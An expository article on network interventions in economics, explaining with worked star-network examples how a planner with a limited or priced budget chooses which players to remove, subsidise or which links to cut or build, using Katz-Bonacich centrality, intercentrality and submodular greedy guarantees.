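# Budget-constrained interventions in networks: which players and links to target when interventions cost money

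## What is a network intervention, and what does it cost?

A network intervention is a change that an outside authority makes to a group whose members influence one another, such as a gang, a school class or an industry. Its effect spreads beyond the members it reaches directly. Economists call the authority the planner and study its problem with game theory. The planner moves first, perhaps by subsidising some members or removing others from the group, and the members then decide how much effort to put in. Each step requires money or staff, so the planner can usually take only a few, and the best choice depends on who influences whom.

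Police forces have to decide where to use limited resources. *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks* (Lindquist and Zenou, 2014) describes how the Chicago police analysed tens of thousands of suspected gang members in 2013. They sent as many as 400 officers a day, on overtime, into just 20 small zones, and concentrated on some 400 people whose associations made them most likely to be involved in a murder, as victim or offender. A ministry that funds industrial research faces the same problem, but it wants to increase activity rather than reduce it. OECD countries spend more than 50 billion dollars a year on support for private research and development, according to *R&D Networks* (König, Liu and Zenou). A firm's research also lowers its research partners' production costs, which gives them reason to produce more and do more research themselves. Both the police and the ministry hope that their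 effect on the people or firms they target will spread to others in the network.

### The game the players are in

Most of the theory rests on one model, the linear-quadratic network game. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ, which may stand for hours of study, crimes or research spending. In the version that Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, call the investment game, the player's payoff is

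Uᵢ = aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − ½aᵢ²

The number bᵢ is the player's standalone return, meaning what one more unit of effort brings in regardless of what anyone else does. The number gᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j (0 if there is no link), and these numbers form the network matrix G. The spillover strength β measures how much a neighbour's effort raises or lowers the value of one's own. The last term is the cost of effort, which grows with the square of the action, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

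A player gains from more effort as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. The next unit brings in bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ and costs aᵢ. Setting the two equal gives the best response:

aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ

Suppose a hub is linked to three leaves, which have no links to one another. Every link has strength 1, every standalone return starts at 1 (the status quo, written b̂ = 1), and β = 0.2, close to the peer effect of 0.17 that Lindquist and Zenou estimate among Swedish co-offenders. Without spillovers, all four players would choose an effort of 1. With them, the hub chooses 1 plus 0.2 times the leaves' combined effort, and each leaf chooses 1 plus 0.2 times the hub's effort. The only efforts that satisfy both conditions are 1.818 for the hub and 1.364 for each leaf, for a total of 5.909. The hub has the same standalone return as the leaves, but it works harder because three players raise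 its return to effort, while only one raises each leaf's.

When β is positive, as here, actions are strategic complements, meaning that players do more when their neighbours do more. If β is negative, they do less, and actions are strategic substitutes. Galeotti and colleagues give the example of clearing snow, where residents have less reason to shovel if the people next door have already done it. With β = −0.2, the same star settles at 0.455 for the hub and 0.909 for each leaf, so the best-connected player does the least.

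Which case applies is an empirical question, and the answer can differ within one trade. In *Crime and Networks*, Lindquist and Zenou (2019) acknowledge that one thief may crowd out another when there is a limited amount to steal. But they consider complements more relevant in practice, because a drug business needs a chemist, a transporter, a salesman and an accountant, and each is worth more when the others are working. Firms in the model of König and colleagues face both effects at once, because research partners help one another while competitors in the same product market take one another's sales.

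### Reading the equilibrium as a count of walks

Writing all the best responses together, with a and b as lists of the players' actions and standalone returns, gives a = b + βGa. Moving the actions to one side and inverting gives the equilibrium:

a = (I − βG)⁻¹b

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The inverse looks opaque, but it expands into a sum that has a direct meaning:

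(I − βG)⁻¹ = I + βG + β²G² + β³G³ + …

The entry for i and j in Gᵏ counts the walks of k steps from i to j. A walk may pass through the same player more than once, although the early papers often call walks "paths". So the inverse counts every walk by which an incentive given to j can reach i, with a walk of k steps weighted by βᵏ. From the hub of the star there is 1 walk of no steps, 3 of one step, 3 of two steps (out to a leaf and back), 9 of three steps, and so on. Weighted this way, the counts sum to 1 + 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.072 + … = 1.818, which is the hub's action.

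A player's discounted count of walks is the player's Katz-Bonacich centrality, a measure that sociologists devised to capture status and power. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proved that each player's equilibrium action equals this centrality whenever all standalone returns are 1. In their fuller game, each player's effort may also discourage everyone else's by a uniform amount, and actions are then proportional to centrality. Analysts already had many centrality measures but no firm reason to prefer one until this result derived a measure from the players' payoffs.

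When links run both ways, a player's Katz-Bonacich centrality gives both the player's own action and the effect of that player's incentive on total activity, and the second is more valuable to a planner. The same count gives both because there are as many walks from i to j as from j to i. Raising the hub's standalone return by 1 increases total activity by 1.818, while raising a leaf's by 1 increases it by 1.364.

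All this requires the sum of discounted walks to be finite, so the discount must shrink each walk's contribution faster than the number of walks grows with length. In the star, two extra steps triple the number of walks, so each step multiplies it by √3, about 1.732, on average. This growth rate is the largest eigenvalue of G. In general, the spectral radius of βG, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, must be below 1. In the example it is 0.2 × 1.732 = 0.346, and the condition would hold in the star for any positive β below 0.577.

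At β = 0.6, effort would climb without end. A unit of extra effort by the hub would prompt 0.6 from each of the three leaves, and their responses would together prompt 1.08 more from the hub, which is more than the original unit. The formula would still give a hub action of −35, but this would not be an equilibrium. The condition therefore requires that the rising cost of effort eventually outweigh the mutual encouragement. It must hold after an intervention as well as before, which matters when a planner proposes to add links.

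### Eigenvectors in plain terms

A planner who changes several players' incentives at once needs to know how the changes combine, and eigenvectors are a convenient way to keep track. An eigenvector of G is a pattern of numbers, one per player. Replacing each player's number with the sum of their neighbours' numbers multiplies the whole pattern by a single factor, the eigenvalue λ.

In the star, suppose the hub has the value √3 and each leaf has the value 1. The values of the hub's neighbours add up to 3, and those of each leaf's neighbours add up to √3, so the sums are the original values multiplied by √3. If the planner changes incentives in this pattern, actions change in the same pattern, multiplied by 1/(1 − βλ). This amplification factor is 1.53 for the star. The pattern is the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, and a player's entry in it is the player's eigenvector centrality,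 which is high for players whose neighbours also score high.

Under complements, other patterns have smaller factors. Raising the hub by √3 and lowering each leaf by 1 pushes every player in the opposite direction from its neighbours. The eigenvalue is −√3 and the factor is only 0.74, so the network reduces the effect of the push by about a quarter. If one leaf is raised and another lowered by the same amount, their effects on the hub cancel, so the eigenvalue is 0 and the factor is 1. Changing β from 0.2 to −0.2 swaps the factors 1.53 and 0.74, because under substitutes, pushing neighbours in opposite directions stops them from crowding one another out.

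Any change in incentives splits into patterns of this kind, known as principal components, and the planner can work out the effect of each separately and add the results. Galeotti and colleagues assume for their theorems that no eigenvalue occurs twice. The star violates this assumption because 0 occurs twice, once for each independent way of raising some leaves' incentives and lowering others' by the same total. This matters little as long as the leaves start out identical.

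### What the planner can change

*Structural Interventions in Networks* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2021) divides interventions into two types. An incentive intervention, which the paper calls a characteristic intervention, changes the standalone returns b but not the network. Examples are a research subsidy, a scholarship and a threat of closer policing. A structural intervention changes the network G. The planner may remove a player, as an arrest does, or change single links, for example by keeping two offenders apart or bringing two laboratories together. One programme can combine both types. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which began in 1996, the police selected a small number of gangs and told them that each gang would answer collectively for any member's violence. This warning was an incentive intervention, while arrests under the same programme would be structural because they remove players.

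The effects of incentive changes add up linearly, so subsidizing the hub and a leaf together has exactly the sum of the effects each subsidy would have alone. The effects of structural changes do not. If the planner cuts the star's links one by one, the first cut lowers total activity by 0.779, from 5.909 to 5.130, the second by 0.630, and the last by 0.500. Each cut removes routes that also ran through other links, so the value of a cut depends on which cuts came before it. A planner can therefore make a fixed ranking of players to receive a small incentive, but not of links to cut or players to remove, which is one reason the structural problem is harder even before costs are considered.

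### Four ways to limit the planner

Without a limit, the problem is trivial because the planner would treat everyone. Researchers have imposed four kinds of limits.

The oldest form of budget is a cap on the number of targets. Ballester and colleagues let the planner remove one player, and they derive a measure called intercentrality to identify the removal that lowers total activity the most. Sun and colleagues limit how many players or links the planner may target and say they model no other costs. A cap suits a detective unit with time for two investigations, but it doesn't reflect differences in the resources each target requires. Convicting a gang's leader may take years, while convicting a courier takes a week.

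Setting a price for each target removes that weakness. Each player or link has its own price, and the prices of the chosen targets must sum to no more than the budget C. The planner must now also decide how many targets to choose, because one expensive target may use up money that could have bought three cheap ones. Suppose the planner wants to raise total activity and can pay a player's price to increase that player's standalone return by 1. The hub is then better value than a leaf only if its price is less than a third higher than the leaf's. Belhaj, Deroïan and Safi (2023), in *Targeting in networks under costly agreements*, study a problem of this kind, in which reaching agreements with players is costly.

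The third limit makes the cost depend on the size of the change. Galeotti and colleagues require that

Σᵢ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)² ≤ C

so that doubling the change in one player's incentive costs four times as much. This favours spreading the budget over many players in unequal doses, and the question becomes how much each should get. The form has become standard. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) carries it over to very large populations, with the squared changes averaged over the players and average utility as the aim. The squares do real work, however. In their *Supplement to "Targeting Interventions in Networks"* (2020), Galeotti, Golub and Goyal show that if cost rises only in proportion to the size of the change, the planner should spend everything on a single player.

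Finally, the budget may limit what the planner actually pays out. In *Network Interventions*, Dasaratha and Shah (2026) let the planner promise a subsidy per unit of effort or link strength. Total spending is the sum of each subsidy multiplied by the effort or link strength that players choose, and it must not exceed the budget. The planner therefore pays for effort that players would have made anyway, and every spillover that raises a subsidised player's effort also raises spending.

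This can change the choice of target considerably. Dasaratha and Shah also let players choose their links, but the effect already appears in the star with fixed links. A subsidy of 0.1 per unit of effort raises total activity by 0.182 if it goes to the hub and by 0.136 if it goes to a leaf, so the hub's gain is a third larger. The planner also pays the hub more, 0.193 compared with 0.147 for a leaf, because the hub was more active to begin with. The gains per unit of money are therefore almost equal, at 0.94 for the hub and 0.93 for the leaf. With standalone returns of 1, a player's action equals the player's centrality, so the centrality that makes the hub influential also makes it expensive to subsidise.

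### Total activity or total welfare

The target also depends on what the planner wants to achieve. One objective is total activity, the sum of the players' actions, which suits police who want less crime or a ministry with a goal for national research spending. The other is total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs.

In the investment game the two are closely related but not the same. At equilibrium, the best response makes the bracket in the payoff formula equal to aᵢ, so the payoff is aᵢ² − ½aᵢ², or ½aᵢ². Total welfare is therefore half the sum of squared actions, which is 4.442 for the star. König and colleagues find the same form for firms, whose equilibrium profit is half the square of their output. The *Supplement* notes that the average squared action equals the square of the mean action plus the variance of actions. A planner who maximises welfare in this game therefore values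 a wide spread of actions as well as a high average, even without any preference for inequality itself.

In the star network, the advantage of targeting the hub over a leaf depends on the objective. A small increase in the hub's standalone return raises total activity 1.33 times as much as the same increase for a leaf. For welfare the ratio is 1.53, because the extra effort comes from players who are already active.

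| | Hub | Each leaf | Hub relative to leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action (equal to Katz-Bonacich centrality, and to the gain in total activity per unit of standalone return) | 1.818 | 1.364 | 1.33 |
| Gain in welfare per unit of standalone return, for a small change | 2.996 | 1.963 | 1.53 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.707 | 0.408 | 1.73 |
| Gain in total activity per unit of money paid, for a subsidy of 0.1 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 1.01 |

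Under the squared cost, a planner who wants to maximize total activity should change incentives in proportion to Katz-Bonacich centrality, while one who wants to maximize welfare and has a large budget should change them roughly in proportion to eigenvector centrality. The two measures become proportional to each other as the spectral radius of βG approaches 1. When the spectral radius is well below 1, as in the star, the two rules can lead to quite different changes in incentives.

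Neither total activity nor total welfare is the right objective in every case. In the snow-clearing game, total welfare is proportional to minus the sum of squared actions, so the planner wants people to have to do less. Smoking among friends has the same mutual encouragement as the investment game, but each person's smoking also harms the others, which lowers welfare without changing anyone's best response. Dasaratha and Shah avoid choosing between the two objectives by allowing any objective that increases with every player's action. This covers total activity, and the investment game's welfare as long as actions are positive, but it excludes the objective of the police, who want the actions to fall.

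## Whom should a planner remove when only the number of removals is limited?

In the first version of the targeting problem that economists solved, the planner may remove any one player at no cost. Police who want to reduce crime face this version. Ballester and colleagues call the best choice the key player, the one whose removal leaves the least total activity among the remaining players.

Removing a player lowers activity in two ways. The player's own effort disappears, and the others do less because they lose that player's encouragement. In the star, removing the hub eliminates its effort of 1.818 and lowers each of the three leaves from 1.364 to 1, for a total loss of 2.909. Removing a leaf eliminates 1.364 and lowers the combined effort of the hub and the other two leaves by 0.415, for a total loss of 1.779. The hub is therefore the key player. Its effort is 33% higher than a leaf's,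 but removing it reduces total activity by 64% more than removing a leaf does.

### Intercentrality

The planner could find the key player by recomputing the equilibrium once for each possible removal. Ballester and colleagues found a formula that needs only the original network. Let M stand for the matrix (I − βG)⁻¹, so that its entry mᵢⱼ is the discounted count of walks from i to j. The entry mᵢᵢ then counts the walks from i back to i. It is never below 1, because it includes the walk of no steps. When all standalone returns are 1, the loss from removing player i is the player's intercentrality:

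intercentrality of i = aᵢ²/mᵢᵢ

The papers print this as bᵢ²/mᵢᵢ, with b as their letter for Katz-Bonacich centrality, which here equals the action aᵢ.

The formula follows from counting walks. Each player's action equals the number of walks that start from that player, so total activity equals the number of walks in the network, and removing i destroys those that pass through i. Each such walk consists of a part that ends when it first reaches i and a part that continues from there. There are aᵢ possible onward parts. There are also aᵢ walks that end at i, but some of them reach i and then make a round trip back to it. Dividing by mᵢᵢ, the number of round trips, leaves only the first arrivals.

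For the hub, mᵢᵢ is 1.136, so there are 1.818/1.136 = 1.6 first arrivals. The walk that begins at the hub contributes 1, and each of the three leaves contributes 0.2. Multiplying 1.6 by the 1.818 onward walks gives 2.909, as before. For a leaf, mᵢᵢ is 1.045, and the result is 1.364²/1.045 = 1.779.

The key player need not be the most active one. Ballester and colleagues show this with two fully linked groups of five and a go-between who has links to two members of each group. The go-between's four contacts have the most links and are the most active players. At β = 0.1 each of them is also a key player, with an intercentrality of 3.28 against 2.92 for the go-between. At β = 0.2 the go-between has the higher intercentrality (41.67 against 40.33) but is still less active (8.33 against 9.17). This is because long walks count for more when β is high, and every walk from one group to the other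 passes through the go-between. The values at β = 0.2 are so large because the discounted sum stops converging at about β = 0.213.

How much a removal reduces crime also depends on competition between criminals. *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2004) applies to the same network a game in which criminals help their associates but also compete with everyone for the same loot. The ranking by intercentrality stays the same, but removals barely reduce total crime. Removing the go-between cuts the discounted number of walks by 45% but total crime by less than 1%, from 0.791 to 0.784. Six of the ten remaining criminals commit more crime than before because they have one fewer competitor. A planner who reads intercentrality as the amount of crime prevented could therefore overestimate that amount many times over.

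Even the ranking can change if players are free to quit. The 2004 paper adds a first stage in which each player chooses between crime and a legal job. At a wage of 0.001, the go-between is still the key player. At 0.003, removing any of the other ten players is better, because the rest of that player's group then finds crime less rewarding than work and quits.

### Turning a change in links into a change in incentives

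Sun and colleagues derive intercentrality in another way, which also covers groups and links. They show that any change in the network has the same effect on everyone's actions as a particular change in standalone returns in the original network. Their argument assumes that actions are complements and that the usual convergence condition holds.

Let the matrix D record the change in links, with 1 for a new link, −1 for a cut one and 0 elsewhere. The new equilibrium a* has to satisfy the best responses in the new network:

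a* = b + β(G + D)a*

Moving the new term next to the standalone returns gives

a* = (b + βDa*) + βGa*

This is the equilibrium condition of the old network, for players whose standalone returns are b + βDa* instead of b. The extra term is zero for anyone whose own links stay the same. If S is the set of players who gain or lose links, only their returns need to change, by

Δb_S = βD_SS a*_S

where the subscript S picks out the entries that belong to those players.

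The new actions a*_S are still unknown at this point, but the old network supplies them. Incentive changes have linear effects there, so a*_S = a_S + M_SS Δb_S. Substituting the expression for Δb_S and solving gives

a*_S = (I − βM_SS D_SS)⁻¹ a_S

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the original network and the proposed change. The effect on total activity is then the sum, over the players in S, of each player's centrality times the change in their standalone return.

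Suppose the planner cuts the link between the hub and one leaf. The hub then chooses 1.522 and the isolated leaf chooses 1. The hub loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of encouragement, and the leaf loses 0.2 × 1.522 = 0.304. Lowering their standalone returns by these amounts in the intact star would produce the same four actions. Total activity falls by 1.818 × 0.2 + 1.364 × 0.304 = 0.779, which matches the loss found by recomputing the equilibrium.

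A removal works in the same way, because the planner can imitate it by lowering a player's standalone return until the player chooses to do nothing. An inactive player has no influence on anyone. Each unit taken off player i's return lowers that player's action by mᵢᵢ, so the reduction needed is aᵢ/mᵢᵢ. For the hub this is 1.6, which takes its return from 1 to −0.6. The three leaves, each now at 1, together add 0.6 of encouragement, so the hub's best response is zero. Multiplying the reduction by the hub's centrality gives intercentrality again.

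### Removing a group

To imitate the removal of a whole group S, the planner has to bring all its members to zero at once. Lowering one member's return also lowers the actions of the others, so the reductions have to take account of one another. The solution is to reduce returns by (M_SS)⁻¹a_S, and the resulting fall in total activity is the group's intercentrality:

a_S′(M_SS)⁻¹a_S

In the papers' notation, the formula is b_S′(M_SS)⁻¹b_S, where the prime turns the column of actions into a row. Temurshoev (2008) had already derived it in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Group*, including for networks with one-way links, although Sun and colleagues write that they know of no comparably simple earlier expression for groups.

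The formula subtracts the overlap between players. In the star, the intercentralities of the hub and one leaf add up to 4.688, but removing both lowers total activity by only 3.909. The sum is 0.779 too high because it double-counts walks that pass through both players. Other things equal, two players are therefore a better pair to remove when few walks run between them. Temurshoev describes this overlap as redundancy and notes that the members of a key group tend to have different contacts.

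Sun and colleagues illustrate how this affects a ranking, using a network of ten players with three links each, again at β = 0.2. All ten have the same centrality, 2.5, so their individual scores differ only because of round trips. The two players who tie for the highest score, 5.35, are linked to each other, and removing both lowers total activity by 8.75. Removing the best pair lowers it by 10.29, although neither member is a key player. Their individual scores are slightly lower, at 5.22, but they are so far apart that the discounted count of walks between them is only 0.016, compared with 0.26 between the two top scorers.

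A more careful planner would remove one top scorer, recompute everyone's score, and choose again. This method does much better in the ten-player network but fails in the network with the go-between. The 2004 paper reports the figures for the latter network.

| How the planner chooses two players | Fall in total activity, ten players (Sun and colleagues) | Fall in total activity, eleven players (Ballester and colleagues) |
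|---|---|---|
| The two highest individual scores | 8.75 | 56.66 |
| One by one, with new scores after the first removal | 10.21 | 56.66 |
| The best pair | 10.29 | 67.22 |

In the eleven-player network, the one-by-one method first removes the go-between, which is the best choice for a planner with only one removal. This separates the two groups, so a second removal can weaken only one of them. The best pair to remove is instead one of the go-between's contacts from each group. Removing them shrinks both groups and eliminates half of the go-between's links, although the go-between stays in the network.

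No known method is sure to find the best group quickly in every large network. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2010) extended the analysis to groups and links in *Delinquent Networks*, and Sun and colleagues cite their proof that the key group problem is NP-hard. Among 100 players there are about 75 million possible groups of five. The formula makes each group quick to check, since it requires inverting a matrix of five rows instead of 100, but it does not reduce the number of groups. Sun and colleagues can rule out some groups, because a group is never better than another of the same size if its members have lower centralities and more walks among themselves. The usual compromise is still to choose players one at a time, and the way walks overlap limits how far the resulting group can fall short of the best one.

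### Cutting a link or building a bridge

Sometimes the planner can separate two players but not remove either. The key link is the one whose loss lowers total activity the most. Applying the equivalence to its two ends gives the loss from cutting the link between i and j:

β × (2(1 + βmᵢⱼ)aᵢaⱼ − β(mᵢᵢaⱼ² + mⱼⱼaᵢ²)) / ((1 + βmᵢⱼ)² − β²mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ)

When β is small, the product aᵢaⱼ dominates, so the key link tends to join two active players. Cutting all three of the star's links lowers total activity by 1.909. Removing the hub lowers it by 1 more, because a hub without links still chooses an effort of 1.

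The reverse task is to build a link where none exists. A case that Sun and colleagues treat at length is a bridge between two separate communities, such as immigrants and the established population, or the staffs of two firms. No walks run between the communities beforehand, so mᵢⱼ is 0 and the gain from joining i to j is

β × (2aᵢaⱼ + β(mⱼⱼaᵢ² + mᵢᵢaⱼ²)) / (1 − β²mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ)

The paper's bridge index is this expression without the leading β. The first term covers walks that cross the bridge once, in either direction. The second covers walks that cross and come back, and the denominator accounts for all further crossings. Between two copies of the star, a hub-to-hub bridge raises total activity by 1.711, a hub-to-leaf bridge by 1.275, and a leaf-to-leaf bridge by 0.940.

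Round trips lower a player's intercentrality but raise the value of a bridge, because a walk that returns to the bridge can cross it again. The best player to connect may therefore differ from the best player to remove. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, at β = 0.25, the planner connects the hub of one network to a second network, where one player has both the highest centrality and the highest intercentrality. The best bridge goes to a different player, who has more round trips, but its index is only slightly higher, at 79.03 against 79.00, and at β = 0.23 the order reverses. When the first network's hub has 17 neighbours instead of seven, the player with more round trips is again the better choice, by a little over 1%. The best player to connect in one network can thus depend on which player is connected in the other, though in these examples a planner who picked the most active player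 on each side would lose very little.

Choosing links one at a time can also fail. Sun and colleagues consider two separate rings of four players at β = 0.21. A planner who can add one link should put it inside a ring, where existing walks between the two players reinforce it. Total activity then reaches 15.47, compared with 15.42 for a link between the rings. With two links, the best plan is to join one player to two members of the other ring, which raises total activity to 17.75. A planner who starts with the best single link can reach only 17.71.

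### Moving a link

A planner may also replace one link with another. Sun and colleagues offer a quick test for this when all standalone returns are 1. For each link, the planner multiplies the centralities of the two players it joins. If the products for the new links add up to more than the products for the links they replace, total activity rises. So moving one end of a link from a less active player to a more active one always raises the total.

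The test works because total activity is a convex function of the link strengths. A straight-line estimate made at the original network therefore never overstates the result:

change in total activity ≥ 2β × (sum of aᵢaⱼ over new links − sum of aᵢaⱼ over cut links)

If the right-hand side is positive, the change must be positive, but if it is negative, the change can have either sign. Suppose the planner cuts the star's link between the hub and the third leaf and joins the first two leaves instead. The product is 2.479 for the cut link and 1.860 for the new one, so the right-hand side is negative. Yet the move turns the star into a triangle and one isolated player, and total activity rises from 5.909 to 6. It rises because the three players in the triangle reinforce one another in a way that the original centralities do not reflect.

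Harkins (2020), in *Network Comparative Statics*, derived the test separately and gives his own example of a change that fails it but still raises activity. His version also covers substitutes, provided that |β| times the total strength of any player's links stays below 1. With substitutes, the rule for moving one end of a link is reversed, so total activity rises when the link goes to the less active player. For both complements and substitutes, the test can confirm a rise but not a fall, so it is more useful to a ministry than to the police. To confirm that a change would reduce crime, the police would have to use the actions in their proposed network and test whether returning to the present network would raise crime.

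### What a limit on numbers leaves out

None of these results accounts for what a target costs, and Sun and colleagues list a budget for cutting and building as their first suggestion for future work. When only the number of targets is limited, the planner has no reason to stop before reaching the limit, because under complements a group always has a higher intercentrality than any smaller group inside it. The planner therefore can't use the model to judge whether the last removal was worth its cost.

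The 2004 paper does discuss one cost, that of mapping the network to find the key player. It shows that removing the key player rather than someone at random gains more when intercentralities vary more. In the star, removing the hub lowers total activity by 41% more than a random removal does on average, while in a ring of identical players the map would be worth nothing because every removal has the same effect. The paper also shows that higher legal wages can make removals more effective, but notes that a planner with a limited budget may have to choose between the two policies.

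The equivalence between links and incentives matches every structural intervention to an incentive intervention with the same outcome, but the two need not cost the same. Removing the hub has the same effect as lowering its standalone return by 1.6, which would cost 1.6² = 2.56 under the standard squared cost of Galeotti and colleagues. The cost of an arrest is the cost of police time, courts and prisons, and nothing in the derivation relates that amount to 2.56.

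For a planner who cares only about total activity, removing the hub is the better choice only if an arrest costs less than 0.95, not 2.56. The matching incentive change costs 2.56 because it reproduces every player's action exactly. This planner can instead spread the reductions over all four players in proportion to their centrality, which lowers total activity by the same 2.91 at a cost of 0.95. Spending 2.56 in this way would lower total activity by 4.77.

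## How do prices change which players and links are worth removing?

When removing player i has a price pᵢ and the planner has a budget C, the task is to find the set S of players that gives

the largest a_S′(M_SS)⁻¹a_S, subject to Σ pᵢ ≤ C

where the sum runs over the players in S. The first expression is the group's intercentrality, the fall in total activity when the planner removes everyone in S. A cap of k removals is the special case in which every price is 1 and the budget is k.

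Suppose removing the hub of the star costs 2, removing a leaf costs 1, and the budget is 2. The planner can then remove either the hub or two leaves. Removing the hub lowers total activity by 2.91, from 5.91 to 3. Removing two leaves lowers it by 3.41, because the hub and the last leaf then choose only 1.25 each. At these prices, removing two leaves is therefore better than removing the hub, even though the hub was the key player when removals were free.

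The result depends on whose effort the planner counts. Removing the two leaves lowers total effort by 3.41, but 2.73 of that is the leaves' own effort and only 0.68 comes from the two remaining players. Removing the hub eliminates 1.82 of its own effort and lowers the remaining players' effort by 1.09. If only the fall among the remaining players counts, perhaps because newcomers will replace anyone arrested, the hub is again the better target. Such a planner can also remove too many people. Removing a leaf as well as the hub reduces the fall from 1.09 to 0.73, because fewer players remain whose effort could fall.

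### More money can change the whole plan

With a budget of 2 and leaves that cost 1 each, the best set includes the hub only if the hub costs no more than a leaf. The planner can then remove the hub and a leaf, which lowers activity by 3.91. If the hub costs more than 1 but no more than 2, removing it leaves too little money to remove a leaf as well. Removing the hub lowers activity by 64% more than removing a leaf, but the best set excludes the hub if it costs even 1% more than a leaf, because the planner can't partly remove a player.

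The best set to remove can therefore change completely as the budget grows. The table below shows the best removals when the hub costs 1.5 and each leaf costs 1.

| Budget | Best set to remove | Fall in total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One leaf | 1.78 |
| 1.5 | The hub | 2.91 |
| 2 | Two leaves | 3.41 |
| 2.5 | The hub and one leaf | 3.91 |
| 3 | Three leaves | 4.91 |
| 4.5 | Everyone | 5.91 |

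A police force that receives 1.5 this year and 0.5 next year cannot follow this table, because it would have to release the hub next year. It does better to wait until then and arrest two leaves. The shadow price of the budget (the gain from a small increase) is also of little use, because it is zero at most budgets. For example, raising the budget from 3 to any amount below 4.5 achieves nothing.

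Choosing what to remove is difficult even when prices are equal. *Objective Transfer in Single-Node Network Criticality* (2026), which measures damage by how many players remain connected, finds that in some networks the best single player to remove is not in any of the best pairs.

The planner may also be able to pay to cut links. Cutting a leaf's link lowers total activity by 0.78, while removing the leaf lowers it by 1.78, because a leaf without links still chooses an effort of 1. As a first purchase, cutting the link is therefore better value only if it costs less than 44% of the price of removing the leaf.

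### Why each further removal adds less

When every player's standalone return is 1, total activity is a discounted count of walks, and removing a set of players destroys every walk that touches the set. Sun and colleagues sort these walks by where they start. Walks that start inside the set add up to the removed players' own effort, and walks that start outside and later reach the set add up to the fall in everyone else's effort. For the two leaves, these totals are 2.73 and 0.68.

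A walk that touches several removed players must count only once, so *Updating Katz centrality by counting walks* (2024) assigns each lost walk to the removed player it reaches first. For example, when the planner removes two leaves, the discounted count of walks that leave the hub and reach a given one of these leaves before the other is 0.208. Multiplying this by the leaf's own count of walks, 1.364, accounts for the ways each walk can continue and gives a loss of 0.284 per leaf. The two losses add up to the 0.568 fall in the hub's effort, from 1.818 to 1.25.

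Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, apply the same division to links by splitting a walk where it first uses one of the chosen links. The loss from removing any mix of players and links is therefore the total weight of all walks that pass through at least one of them.

Under complements every walk has a positive weight, so one removal never raises the value of another. Suppose one set of removals contains a smaller one. Adding player i to the larger set destroys only the walks that touch i and avoid that whole set. These walks also avoid the smaller set, so adding i to the smaller set destroys at least as many. This property, a form of diminishing returns, is called submodularity. In the star, the first leaf removed lowers total activity by 1.78, the second by 1.63 and the third by 1.50. The value of removing the hub falls faster, from 2.91 in the full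 star to 2.13, 1.50 and 1 as the leaves are removed.

No set of removals can lower activity by more than the sum of what each removal would achieve alone, so the planner can quickly check how close a plan is to the best possible. If removing the hub costs 2 and removing a leaf costs 1, the hub alone lowers activity by 1.45 per unit of money and a leaf alone by 1.78. A budget of 2 therefore cannot lower activity by more than 2 × 1.78 = 3.56. Removing two leaves achieves 96% of this limit, so the planner knows without examining other plans that none can be much better.

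### What choosing one at a time can guarantee

Ballester and colleagues showed that finding the key group is NP-hard. Prices cannot make the general problem easier, because it includes the case where all prices are equal. Prices also add a difficulty that exists even when players do not influence one another. If players differ in their standalone returns and prices, the planner faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity.

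When only the number of targets is capped, submodularity guarantees that a planner who repeatedly picks the target with the largest effect, recomputing the effects after every choice, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total effect. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) use the same property for a marketing problem in which a firm chooses a few people to start the spread of a product.

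To prove this, suppose the planner may remove k players and has already chosen some. Adding all k members of the best group would close the remaining gap to the best possible result. Because of diminishing returns, their separate effects add up to at least their joint effect, so at least one of them alone would close at least 1/k of the gap. The planner's next choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap, which is below 1/e, or about 37%.

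For two removals, choosing one at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the largest possible fall in activity. In the network of two groups and a go-between, it achieved a fall of 56.66 when 67.22 was possible, or 84%. But the guarantee applies to the activity prevented, and a police force may care more about the activity that remains. Choosing one at a time leaves 35.0, which is 43% more crime than the 24.4 left by removing the best pair.

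When prices are unequal, choosing the target with the largest effect per unit of price can go wrong, even in the star. Suppose the hub costs 1.5, each leaf costs 1, and the budget is 2. Removing the hub has an effect of 1.94 per unit of price, compared with 1.78 for a leaf, so the planner removes the hub. The remaining 0.5 is too little to remove a leaf, so the total effect is 2.91, whereas removing two leaves would have achieved 3.41.

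The loss can be far larger. Suppose a hub with 20 leaves costs 100 to remove, an offender with no links costs 0.5, and the police cannot remove the leaves at any price. At β = 0.2, removing the hub lowers total activity by 125, or 1.25 per unit of money. Removing the unconnected offender lowers it by only 1, but that is 2 per unit of money. A planner with a budget of 100 who starts with the highest reduction per unit of money removes the unconnected offender and can no longer afford the hub. This achieves less than 1% of the possible reduction, and in larger networks the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

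Khuller, Moss and Naor repaired the method in *The Budgeted Maximum Coverage Problem* (1999). The planner follows the ratio, compares the result with the best single affordable target, and takes the better of the two. This always achieves at least half of the 63%, or about 32%. To recover the full 63%, the planner can start from every affordable group of up to three targets, add to each group by following the ratio, and keep the best result. Sviridenko showed in 2004 that this works for every submodular objective that never decreases as targets are added. This version is much slower, since 100 players form 161,700 groups of three. The guarantee also doesn't cover a planner who counts only the fall among the remaining players, because that fall can shrink as more targets are added.

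### Substitutes and competition

The argument works only if every walk has a positive weight. When actions are substitutes, β is negative, so walks with an odd number of steps have negative weights, and destroying them raises activity. Removing one player can then make removing another more valuable.

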